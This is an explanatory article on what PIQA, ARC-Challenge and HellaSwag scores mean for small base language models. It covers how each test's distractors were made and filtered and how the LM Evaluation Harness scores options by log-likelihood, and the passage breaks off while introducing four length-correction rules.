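# What PIQA, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores say about small language models

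## Small pretrained models and why they are tested this way

PIQA, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are English multiple-choice tests that researchers use to compare language models, usually under the heading "commonsense reasoning". A PIQA question gives an everyday goal and two proposed ways to reach it, only one of which works. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of school science exam questions, usually with four answer choices. A HellaSwag question gives the opening of a short passage from a video description or how-to article, followed by four possible endings.

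Small base models are the reason these tests are still interesting. A base model is trained only to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation, but they make many of their most expensive decisions before that stage, so they need a way to measure the base model by itself.

"Small" refers to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that are set during training. The cutoff is a convention. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 70 such models, puts it at 5 billion because models with 7 billion parameters still ran mostly in data centres in September 2024. Here, a small model is one with up to about 3 billion. Some people build small models to run on laptops, phones and watches, or on machines that need a response faster than a distant server can provide one. *IronLLM*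 (2026), for example, describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters for use on board robots. Others build them because they cannot afford anything larger. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch on a few hundred to a few thousand dollars of rented computing time.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list that developers draw up before training. The most common way to build the list is to start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that most often occurs together. A frequent English word ends up as one token and a rare one as several. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) used this method as the baseline for comparing tokenizers. The list that OpenAI made for its 2019 model GPT-2, which Ganesan and colleagues still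 used, has 50,257 tokens.

Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

The same machinery gives a probability to a whole phrase. One multiplies the probability of the first token, given the text before it, by the probability of the second, given that text and the first token, and so on to the end:

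P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Suppose the context is "To dry a wet boot overnight, fill it with", the two candidate endings are "crumpled newspaper" and "cold soup", and each word is one token. The probabilities here are invented. If the model assigns 0.02 to "crumpled" and then 0.30 to "newspaper", the first ending has a probability of 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. If it assigns 0.01 to "cold" and then 0.003 to "soup", the second has a probability of 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.00003. The first ending is 200 times as probable, so it counts as the model's answer.

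Programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a product of dozens of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. A token's log-probability is zero if the token is certain and more negative the less probable it is. The sum over an answer's tokens is the answer's log-likelihood. "Crumpled newspaper" gets −3.9 − 1.2 = −5.1, and "cold soup" gets −4.6 − 5.8 = −10.4. The answer with the log-likelihood nearer to zero counts as the model's choice. A longer answer has more negative terms in its sum, so most published scores include a correction for length.

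### Why the model does not write its answer

Asking a small base model a question and grading its reply works badly. Its training does not single out an answer as the right continuation of a question. On the web, a quiz question is often followed by another quiz question, so a model that responds with another question is doing what it was trained to do. Grades for such replies would depend both on whether the model can tell the right answer from the wrong ones and on whether it happens to reply in a form that a program can mark.

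In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a study of HellaSwag, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) asked for written answers only from models of about 32 billion parameters, whose instruction-trained versions were more likely to keep to the required format. For models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, they used only log-likelihoods. They cited earlier work in which prompting made small models look less capable than they were, because the prompt itself added demands.

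Early in training, even answering with a letter is hard for a model. *IronLLM* followed two training runs from the start on three large exams with four-option questions. When the prompt listed the options as A to D, both runs stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, and their curves kept crossing. When the program instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the curves were smooth and distinguishable. A developer choosing between two recipes after a few days of training needs scores that can separate them that early.

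The usual procedure is the one *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) sets out for HellaSwag and PIQA. The model receives no instruction or chat format and doesn't write an answer freely. Instead, a program appends each candidate answer to the question, reads off the answer's log-likelihood and picks the highest. Most groups use the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI, whose settings determine the details. This method produces an answer to every question, and the same model gets essentially the same score on every run. However, the score measures only recognition, so a model can give the right ending the highest probability of four and still be unable to generate it.

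In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the question. In a few-shot test, the prompt first shows a few other questions, often five, with their correct answers. These examples do not change the model's parameters and only make it clearer what kind of continuation should follow. On these tests, they can make very little difference to a small model's score. *CART* (2026), which tests a transformer that reuses its layers, reports 28.0% zero-shot and 28.4% with five examples on HellaSwag, and 21.8% and 23.0% on ARC-Challenge.

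Both of those ARC-Challenge figures are below chance level, the score expected from random guessing. Chance level is 50% on PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and about 25% on ARC-Challenge, where a few questions have more or fewer than four options. Scores have to be compared with chance level because 62% is 37 points above it on HellaSwag but only 12 points above it on PIQA. A model can score below chance because it does not guess at random, and it will do so if it regularly gives the highest probability to a certain kind of wrong answer.

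### Who runs the tests, and on what

Researchers often use these scores to compare training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on three collections of web text. On ARC-Challenge, FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational pages, came first with 23.4%, and C4, a more general one, came last with 20.7%. On HellaSwag the order was reversed, with 32.4% for C4 and 31.8% for FineWeb-Edu. Both rankings are weak evidence, because the HellaSwag gap is only about half a point and all the ARC-Challenge scores are below chance. But people typically have to interpret differences of about this size.

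Other groups hold the data fixed and change the model. Lee and colleagues trained four models of about 1.5 billion parameters on the same multilingual text, each with a different way of splitting it into tokens or similar units. The model using ordinary byte-pair encoding scored 54.4% on HellaSwag and 72.3% on PIQA, while the Byte Latent Transformer, which has no fixed list of tokens, scored 44.8% and 66.1%. All four scored between 24.7% and 28.4% on ARC-Challenge, so that test did little to distinguish them. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changed the training objective instead. Adding a new term to it when training a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch raised PIQA from 64.5% to 68.5% and ARC-Challenge from 22.0% to 24.5%.

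*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) shows that such comparisons can hide differences between models. It compares two models with 350 million parameters each, one working on groups of bytes and the other on ordinary tokens. Both scored exactly 28.46% on HellaSwag before any correction for length. They agreed on 8,700 of the 10,042 questions, and their differences on the other 1,342 happened to cancel out.

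A third use is to check what a model has lost after being changed to run with fewer computing resources. *IronLLM* comes with a "Light" variant, which trades some ability for faster operation and easier quantization (storing each parameter in fewer bits). The variant is a separately designed model, so it is only a rough stand-in for a compressed one. It scored about 5.5 points lower on average across 19 tests, and more than 8 points lower on grade-school arithmetic problems. But it scored only 3.4 points lower on ARC-Challenge and less than one point lower on HellaSwag, and its PIQA score rose very slightly. Anyone who had looked only at PIQA and HellaSwag would have thought the Light variant had lost almost no ability.

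Small models are tested on PIQA, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag partly out of habit, since a new model needs scores on the same tests as its predecessors, and partly because many of the hundreds of other tests give no usable results at this size. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how tests were chosen for its models of 150 million parameters. Every version of the model scored 0% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so that test could not distinguish between them. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were among the five tests kept, because their scores varied by at least two points between versions and put the versions in a plausible order. This is a modest standard, since it shows that scores differ between versions but not why.

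### Where scores stand in late 2026

Two recent papers each tested a range of base models with a single set-up. Ganesan and colleagues tested eleven models of 124 to 600 million parameters. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) tested larger ones, including several released in 2026. The table shows a selection of the scores in per cent, with one model of 9 billion parameters for comparison.

| Base model | Parameters | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | Measured by |
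|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50 | 25 | about 25 | – |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 62 | 31 | 23 | Ganesan and colleagues |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 68 | 40 | 24 | Ganesan and colleagues |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 71 | 56 | 38 | Ganesan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 72 | 55 | 40 | Vollmer |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.9 billion | 75 | 66 | 46 | Vollmer |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 78 | 74 | 46 | Vollmer |
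| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 81 | 80 | 57 | Vollmer |

HellaSwag separates small models more widely than PIQA does. From GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 3B, scores span 43 points on HellaSwag and only 16 on PIQA. ARC-Challenge barely distinguishes the weakest models from one another. Seven of the eleven that Ganesan and colleagues tested scored below 25% on it, about what guessing would get. Size explains only part of the ranking. SmolLM2-360M is smaller than Pythia-410M but scores 16 points higher on HellaSwag, and it was trained on 4 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. In Ganesan and colleagues' results, the ranking followed the amount of training text more closely than the number of parameters.

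HellaSwag scores vary widely among models with around 1 billion parameters. Chizhov and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and their scores ranged from about 41% to 70%. The two 32-billion-parameter models they tested scored between 84% and 92%, depending on the model and on whether it wrote its answer or had its probabilities compared. HellaSwag's questions were meant to be ones that people would answer correctly about 95% of the time, so the larger models have little room to improve.

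Further training can bring even mid-sized models close to the top. Vollmer also tested versions of these models trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3.5 9B reached 97% on ARC-Challenge, 91% on PIQA and 84% on HellaSwag. The extra training can't be credited with the whole rise on ARC-Challenge, from 57% to 97%, because scores on that test also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. The base model Qwen3-0.6B scored 38% when Ganesan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts, and 66% in *IronLLM*, where the prompt listed the options with letters. A score therefore means little unless the set-up is known, and results from different papers can seldom be ranked together.

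Comparing scores looks safer when the models are tested in the same set-up. In the HellaSwag runs of Chizhov and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B got about 62% of the questions right and Gemma 3 1B about 59%, and a developer choosing a model to build on could easily conclude that Llama is better. Groups use gaps of this size to decide which training data to buy computing time for, which design to keep and which model to release. What can one conclude when one small model scores 62% on HellaSwag and another 58%?

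## What the three tests ask and how they were built

The meaning of a four-point gap on HellaSwag depends partly on what the questions ask and where the wrong answers came from. Examiners wrote the wrong answers, or distractors, for ARC; a language model generated them for HellaSwag; and paid online workers wrote them for PIQA. In each case, the developers also used a program to remove material that was too easy to solve from surface statistics. These are regularities in wording, such as which words tend to occur near each other, that a program can use without working out what the question implies. Each filter removed only some of these regularities.

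### ARC: science questions that two programs got wrong

In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence published 7,787 multiple-choice science questions that examiners had written for schoolchildren aged roughly 8 to 13. Most exam boards release only a few practice papers, so the team spent several months looking for questions. About two-thirds of the Challenge Set comes from one supplier, which the team did not name. Questions average about 20 words, and options average four or five. According to *MIRA* (2026), 3,530 of the 3,548 test questions have four options, and the rest have three or five.

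School exams contain many questions that a simple program can answer, and those questions had dominated the scores on earlier exam-based tests. Clark and colleagues separated them out by running two such programs on every question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and 1,172 of these are in the test portion that researchers use today. The other 5,197 became the Easy Set, or ARC-Easy.

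One of the programs was a search engine with 280 gigabytes of web text. For each option, it searched for the sentence that best matched the question and option together. The sentence had to share at least one content word with the question and one with the option. The program chose the option whose sentence matched best.

The other program relied on word association, which it measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

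PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here x is a word or short phrase from the question, y is one from an option, and p(x, y) is the probability that both occur within the same ten words of web text. The product p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if x and y were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "barometer" occurs in one stretch of ten words in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in one stretch in 100 million. If they actually occur together in one stretch in 500,000, which is 200 times as often, their PMI is log 200, or about 5.3. For each option, the program averaged the PMI over all pairs of a phrase from the question and a phrase from the option. It then picked the option with the highest average.

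One of the team's examples asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. The search engine found several sentences stating that barometers measure air pressure, and "barometer" and "pressure" have a high PMI. The question went into the Easy Set because both programs answered it correctly, though one correct answer would have been enough.

The other question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. The correct answer is luster, the way a surface reflects light. The search engine found no sentence like "luster can be determined by looking", and "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness" and "mass", so both programs got it wrong. That makes it a Challenge question. A pupil can solve it by knowing what luster is and noticing that the other properties require a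 scale or a scratch test.

Because of this selection, the option that the PMI program associated most strongly with a Challenge question is always a distractor, apart from a few ties. A model that answered by exactly these associations would score close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The PMI program scored 77.8% on the Easy Set and 2.0% on the Challenge Set, where it got partial credit for ties. A program with similar but not identical associations should score between zero and chance. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* reports such a case, in which the search engine scored 62.6% on the Easy Set and 20.3% on the Challenge Set when the team gave it a different collection of science text. The team thought that some of the same distractors probably had matching sentences in both collections.

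Small language models show a similar pattern. *Pythia* (2023), which describes a family of base models trained on the same text, reports ARC-Challenge scores of 18.1% for the model with 70 million parameters, 18.8% for 160 million, 21.3% for 410 million and 24.4% for 1 billion. The standard errors are a little over one point, so bad luck does not explain why the lowest scores are below chance. On ARC-Easy, the same four models scored between 37% and 57%. Across the two test sets combined, even the smallest model gets about 31% right, which is above chance. Its ARC-Challenge score is lower because the filter put many of the questions it gets wrong into that set.

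Misleading associations are a plausible reason for this, but probably not the only one. Ganesan and colleagues measured 24.8% for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model after correcting for answer length, so a preference for short options may account for much of the shortfall. But the 21.8% in *CART* is below chance even with a length correction. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, suggested that weak models are misled in the same way on other filtered tests, because the filter selects items that contradict the simple rules of thumb those models rely on.

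Neither program scored the options without the question, so neither could detect clues in the options themselves, such as a right answer that is longer or more carefully worded than the others. The Challenge Set also includes questions that take little thought. One asks which element makes up most of the air we breathe. A pupil only has to know that it is nitrogen, and the PMI program presumably got it wrong because "breathe" tends to appear near "oxygen".

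### What kind of reasoning ARC requires

Clark and colleagues presented ARC as a test that demands more knowledge and reasoning than earlier question sets. They mentioned commonsense knowledge only as one of several things the questions might require. Papers that use ARC-Challenge today often describe it more loosely. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, calls it a test of "commonsense and scientific reasoning". That description fits some questions, such as one about where a sidewalk will feel hottest on a clear day. But ARC is a science exam, and many of its questions require having learned some science.

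Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 Challenge questions by the knowledge and reasoning they seemed to need, but didn't define the categories. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) defined seven types of knowledge, including definitions, basic facts, causes and experiments. It also defined nine types of reasoning, including comparison, analogy, matching the wording of a known fact, and "multihop" reasoning, which combines at least two facts. Ten annotators then labelled questions using these types, and at least three of them labelled each of 192 questions.

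The annotators agreed reasonably well about types of knowledge and hardly at all about types of reasoning. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning. The second value is doubtful, because with three annotators per question the standard formula cannot go below −0.5, but simple counts also show less agreement about reasoning. All the annotators of a question agreed on the main type of knowledge for 64 of the 192 questions, and on the main type of reasoning for only 27. When Boratko and colleagues combined the annotators' rankings, "basic facts" came first for 78 questions, and knowledge of how objects behave in space came first for only 6.

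One of their examples, a question about how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another, suggests why the reasoning labels failed. Someone who has read that trees turn solar energy into chemical energy only has to match that sentence to an option, while someone who has read only that plants do this must also recall that trees are plants and combine the two facts. The reasoning a question requires therefore depends on what the person answering it already knows or, for a language model, on what was in its training text. If one model beats another on ARC-Challenge, it may be better at combining facts, or its training text may have included more direct statements of the facts it needed.

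The facts available to a program can greatly affect its score. In a small experiment in the same paper, Boratko and colleagues gave 47 questions to a program that extracts answers from a text. It got 7 right with sentences from an automatic search and 27 right with sentences that the annotators had chosen.

### HellaSwag: distractors written by a language model

HellaSwag asks what happens next. One of its items comes from the caption of a shaving video. In the opening, or context, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. The four possible endings are, in shortened form:

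- he does something with a washer and dryer and scrubs the floor
- he wipes another person's face, and someone plays a flute
- he eats on a ladder while still talking
- he holds up a razor and starts to shave

The last ending is correct because it is what the original caption described. The context doesn't mention shaving. A reader identifies the right ending partly from the beard and partly because the other endings make little sense.

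Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built about 70,000 such items for *HellaSwag*. About 25,000 use captions from ActivityNet, a collection of videos of everyday activities, and 45,000 use passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. People had written all the contexts and correct endings for other purposes. The first GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, generated the distractors.

The team used a machine to write the wrong answers because people who write them tend to leave artifacts, which are surface differences between right and wrong options that result from how a dataset was made. But machine-generated text has artifacts too. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a test that some of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier, had this problem. Its 113,000 items were based on video and film captions, with wrong answers generated by an older kind of language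 model. People scored 88% on the test. Google's BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words, soon reached 86%, and it kept most of that score even when the researchers removed the contexts. With HellaSwag, the team tried to fix the problem by using a better generator and a stronger filter.

That filter uses a procedure called adversarial filtering, which the team had introduced with SWAG. For HellaSwag, it worked as follows:

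1. A language model generates many possible endings for each context. The program provisionally assigns some of them as distractors, nine for a video caption and five for a WikiHow passage, and keeps the others in reserve.
2. The program randomly splits the items into a training part (80%) and a held-out part (20%).
3. It trains a filter model on the training part to tell the real ending from generated ones. The filter was BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, and it started again from its original pretrained state in every round.
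4. The filter then scores the endings in the held-out part. A distractor counts as easy if its score is lower than that of the real ending. The program replaces some easy distractors with endings from the reserve that receive higher scores.
5. The program makes a new random split and repeats the procedure until the filter's accuracy stops falling.

On each new random split, the program replaces distractors that show a regularity the filter can learn from one part of the data and use on another. By the end, the filter does badly however the data is divided. On the video items, BERT-Large's accuracy fell to 25.5%, about chance. With distractors from SWAG's older generator, the same procedure could not push it below about 75%. The WikiHow items stayed easier, at about 41%. Their endings are three times as long, so the generator had more room for detectable mistakes.

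A distractor may survive this procedure because it is a good ending. At this stage, people answered only 60% of the video items correctly. The team therefore showed workers each context with six endings, one real and five generated. They replaced generated endings that workers found realistic, repeated this over several rounds and kept the three distractors that workers liked least. They also dropped contexts where workers did not reliably prefer the real ending. Human accuracy on the video items rose to 94%.

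These human checks made the items easier for BERT too, because endings that people reject as absurd often have flaws that a model can also detect. BERT scored 51.7% on the finished video items, twice its score after filtering, although longer training on the final dataset may explain some of the increase.

Zellers and colleagues reported these scores on the whole test set, where chance level is 25%:

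- People scored 95.6%. This figure is the majority vote of five workers, estimated from a sample of items.
- BERT-Large scored 47.3%. It was the best of the models tested, even though it had also been the filter.
- The first GPT scored 41.7%.
- fastText, a simple program that ignores word order almost entirely, scored 31.6%. Some information about the right answer therefore remained in the choice of words.

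The researchers were testing what they called "commonsense natural language inference", the ability to work out what is likely to follow from a described event. They argued that people do this by imagining the situation, while BERT quickly learns the surface patterns of a particular dataset. In one WikiHow item, for example, the passage advises pupils to blame technology for unfinished homework, and the correct ending points out that teachers have had technical problems too. BERT-Large chose a rambling ending about a laptop and a fast-moving plane, which has more words about technology.

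The HellaSwag paper warned that future models might answer its items only by picking up on spurious patterns, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It recommended that researchers then build a new version, using those models as the filter. Developers of small models still use the 2019 items.

### PIQA: a solution and a trick

PIQA tests knowledge of how to do things with everyday objects. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (*PIQA*, 2019) wanted to test knowledge that people seldom write down. Hardly anyone writes, for example, that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, so a model that learns only from text might never learn this.

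In one item, the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. In the first solution, you squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it, and the suction lifts the yolk. In the second, you place the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing, which supposedly also creates suction. The first is correct because squeezing forces air out of the bottle and letting go draws the yolk in, while continued pushing creates no suction. The two solutions use almost the same words, so their topic doesn't help identify the correct one.

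The same worker wrote the goal, the correct solution and the wrong one, which the instructions called the "trick". A trick had to sound reasonable but be wrong for a subtle reason. When the team first asked for ideas without a prompt, people kept thinking of forks, knives, hammers and drills. So the team gave each worker a link to Instructables, a website where people explain how to build, cook and repair things, and asked for two tasks that the page brought to mind. Other workers then checked the items, and the team removed those the checkers disagreed on, including many that required expert knowledge.

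In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words, so a model mostly can't use length or general style as a clue. For making an outdoor pillow, for example, the choices are to blow into a tin can or into a trash bag. A model could still get this item right either by representing the fact that cans are rigid or by assigning a higher probability to the phrase "blow into a trash bag". In some items both solutions work, and the right answer is the more convenient one.

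The team then removed items with a program called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WinoGrande*, along with a test in which a model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Adversarial filtering replaces easy distractors with harder ones, so it needs a large supply of generated text. AFLite deletes whole items instead, so it also works on items people have written.

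For PIQA, the team first trained BERT-Large on 5,000 items and used it to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. AFLite then trains many simple linear classifiers, each on a different random subset of the embeddings, to predict which option is correct. Every item gets a score:

score(item) = correct predictions / all predictions by classifiers that did not train on the item

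For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained 64 classifiers in each round and set the threshold at 0.75. If 50 of the 64 had not trained on a certain item, and 40 of those 50 predicted its answer correctly, the item would score 0.8 and AFLite could delete it. In each round, AFLite deletes up to 500 of the highest-scoring items above the threshold, and it stops when fewer than 500 qualify. The reasoning is that if a crude classifier can predict an item's answer from patterns in other items, the item probably contains an artifact.

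AFLite can find artifacts that word counts miss. In one *WinoGrande* item, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because it finds "them" exciting. A program can match the positive word "exciting" to the positive word "loved" without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with a filter based on PMI, the measure used for ARC. They measured how far apart items with different correct answers lay in the embeddings. The PMI filter reduced this distance only from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12. The comparison favours AFLite because it works on the same embeddings, but the result still suggests that a filter like ARC's misses a lot. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) later argued that AFLite can also remove items with artifacts nobody had identified beforehand.

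On the finished PIQA test set, where guessing earns 50%, BERT-Large scored 66.8% and the first GPT 69.2%. The best model was RoBERTa-Large, a version of BERT that Facebook trained more carefully on more text, with 77.1%. People scored 94.9%, again by majority vote, but they answered the development items and had done well on a qualifying test. The researchers had to search the web to verify some of the answers.

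RoBERTa's accuracy depended heavily on which word differed between the two solutions. It was about 90% when the word was "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". For "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", it was close to chance. Bisk and colleagues concluded that the best models of the time did not understand some very basic physical properties. They wanted PIQA to support a broader argument that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. They added that a model might match people after heavy training on similar questions, but that this was "very much *not the point*".

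### What filtering does to a score

BERT scored lowest of the three models on PIQA, although it usually beat the first GPT on other tests. The researchers weren't surprised, because they had used BERT to filter the questions. Phang and colleagues later studied this effect by applying the filtering method, AFLite, to four other tests, using 18 different models as filters. Models did especially badly on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. AFLite also kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

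The direct handicap probably matters little for today's small models, because GPT-2, Pythia and SmolLM2 do not derive from BERT and there is no obvious reason why a BERT filter would favour one of them. But filtering also changes what the score measures. As *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out, it can remove items that test a necessary skill because the filter model already has that skill. A PIQA score of 70% therefore means that a model got 70% of the items right after a 2018 model had helped to remove the easy ones, not that it knows 70% of everyday physical facts.

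### Models that trained on the questions and models that did not

The early HellaSwag and PIQA scores are a poor basis for judging a small model today, because they came from fine-tuned models. Researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on labelled items from the same dataset, more than 16,000 in PIQA's case, before testing it on new ones. The model produced a number for each option, and the training adjusted its parameters so that the correct option tended to get the highest number.

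Researchers now usually test small base models without any such preparation. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), for example, evaluates models zero-shot on the validation sets of HellaSwag (10,042 items) and PIQA (1,838 items). The table compares validation scores from the original papers with scores that Ganesan and colleagues measured zero-shot.

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the dataset? | HellaSwag | PIQA |
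|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT (2018) | 124 million | Yes | 42 | 71 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | Yes | 47 | 67 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | Yes | – | 79 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | No | 31 | 62 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | No | 56 | 71 |
| People | – | – | 96 | 95 |

The first GPT and the smallest GPT-2 are about the same size, but the first GPT, which was fine-tuned, scores 11 points higher on HellaSwag and 9 points higher on PIQA. The two models differ in other ways, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole gap. SmolLM2-360M was not trained on labelled HellaSwag items for the test, yet it beats the fine-tuned BERT-Large by 9 points. This is a considerable advance, but it doesn't show whether SmolLM2 is better at imagining situations or at recognising natural English.

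The difference in procedure also affects which shortcuts a model can use. A fine-tuned model can learn from thousands of labelled examples that right answers in a dataset tend to have a certain style, and the filters were designed to make that harder. A base model tested zero-shot can use only the probability of each option's text. SWAG's filter included a component that used this kind of probability, but HellaSwag and PIQA used BERT classifiers as filters, so neither dataset was directly filtered against the method that now produces most of the scores.

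## How the evaluation harness turns probabilities into a score

A dataset supplies only questions, options and correct answers. Most groups rely on EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness to set the text a base model reads and the method for comparing the options. The choice of scoring rule alone can change a small model's HellaSwag score by more than ten points.

The LM Evaluation Harness project page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, describes how the harness's developers choose prompts. If people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, the developers use it. If not, they look for a clear official implementation, and then for a procedure that people who evaluate models agree on. They discourage comparing scores from different papers, but they expect people to do it anyway, so they try to stay close to what other groups do.

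The latest packaged version of the LM Evaluation Harness, 0.4.13, came out on 31 August 2026. The online documentation already covers version 0.5, which reorganises the scoring code. According to the *Migration Guide*, existing task files work without changes.

The method requires a model's log-probabilities, which anyone who has the model's parameters can compute. The chat services of OpenAI and Anthropic do not supply them to the harness, so the harness can test those models only on answers they generate.

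### From a dataset item to a prompt

Each test has a task file with templates that define how the harness builds a prompt from an item. Double braces mark a slot for text from the dataset, and `\n` is a line break.

| Test | Prompt | Options | Items scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | `Question: {{goal}}\nAnswer:` | The two solutions | 1,838 (validation set) |
| ARC-Challenge | `Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:` | The answer texts, without letters | 1,172 (test set) |
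| HellaSwag | `{{query}}`, which contains a topic label and the context | The four endings | 10,042 (validation set) |

The harness puts "Question:" in front of PIQA goals, even though many of them, such as "To make an outdoor pillow", are not questions. The test therefore also measures how well a model handles a slightly odd prompt.

According to the guide *Your First Task*, the LM Evaluation Harness uses a dataset's test set if the task file names one and the validation set if it doesn't. It uses the test set for ARC, whose test answers are public, and the validation sets for HellaSwag and PIQA, whose test answers are not. Zellers and colleagues withheld HellaSwag's test answers and set up a leaderboard to score models on the test set.

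HellaSwag needs more preparation than PIQA or ARC-Challenge. A short helper program fills the `query` slot with the topic label of the video or article, a colon and the two parts of the context. In video items, the second part is usually the start of the sentence the model has to complete, such as "the man". The program capitalises the first letter of this part using a Python function that also puts all its other letters in lower case.

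The program then removes formatting marks that WikiHow's articles left in the text. It replaces the mark "[title]" with a full stop, deletes anything else in square brackets and reduces double spaces to single ones. Take an invented article about boots, filed under "Home and Garden":

- **Before:** [header] How to dry wet boots [title] Remove the insoles. [step] Wet insoles hold water.
- **After:** Home and Garden: How to dry wet boots. Remove the insoles. Wet insoles hold water.

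The endings go through the same clean-up, but they get no label.

The label can make an item easier. The context about the bearded man never mentions shaving, but the video's label is probably "Shaving", given its subject. If so, the harness's prompt begins with "Shaving:", and a model can find the right ending by matching the label to the word "razor".

### One pass for each option

For the ARC question about minerals, for example, the prompt is "Question: Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", followed by a new line with "Answer:". The harness makes four copies of this prompt and adds a different option to each: luster, mass, weight or hardness. In this cloze format, the model never sees the options together. The LM Evaluation Harness guide *Prompt Formats* also describes a lettered format, which lists all the options in the prompt.

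The harness puts a single space between the prompt and the option. Most tokenizers treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so "luster" with a space in front is a different token, or series of tokens, from "luster" without one. If a prompt already ended in a space, the model would have to continue from a sequence that rarely occurs in ordinary text. The harness's guide therefore warns people who write task files not to add spaces of their own.

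The model processes each of the four texts in one pass and outputs probabilities for every position. The harness then adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, leaving out the prompt's.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "luster" into two tokens, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −6.6 and −0.4. The log-likelihood of "luster" is then −7.0. The low first number means that the model did not expect this word, and the second means that the rest was easy to predict once the word had begun. With invented values for the other options, the results might be:

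| Option | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| luster | −7.0 |
| mass | −5.2 |
| weight | −4.8 |
| hardness | −4.5 |

The harness takes "hardness" as the model's answer because it has the highest log-likelihood. The correct answer is "luster", so the item gets a 0. A correct choice would have earned a 1. The final score is the average over all items, so a model that gets 440 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions right scores 37.5%.

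The average doesn't reflect how close each decision was. "Luster" would score 0 whether it had lost by 0.01 or by 20. A model can therefore become much better at predicting the right answers during training without any change in its score, as long as the distractors stay slightly ahead. The score can also change sharply after a small change in the model's predictions, if many close decisions flip at about the same time.

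Along with each option's log-likelihood, the harness receives a yes-or-no flag, according to the LM Evaluation Harness page *Concepts & Architecture*. The flag is "yes" if the model would have written exactly that option by always continuing with its most probable token. The usual scores don't use the flag. It would be "yes" for very few HellaSwag endings, because a sentence can continue in many ways.

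The number of passes grows with the number of options. HellaSwag takes 40,168 passes and PIQA takes 3,676. For a small model, these passes take little enough compute to repeat many times during training.

### Four ways to compare the options

Picking the option with the highest log-likelihood puts long options at a disadvantage. EleutherAI has published an overview of four scoring rules that differ in how they handle option length. All four start from the option's log-likelihood, written LL(option | prompt).

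An invented item with two options shows how the scoring methods can give different results. Option A has 10 tokens and 40 bytes. Its log-likelihood is −20 after the prompt and −22 without it. Option B has 16 tokens and 100 bytes. Its log-likelihood is −40 after the prompt and −50 without it.

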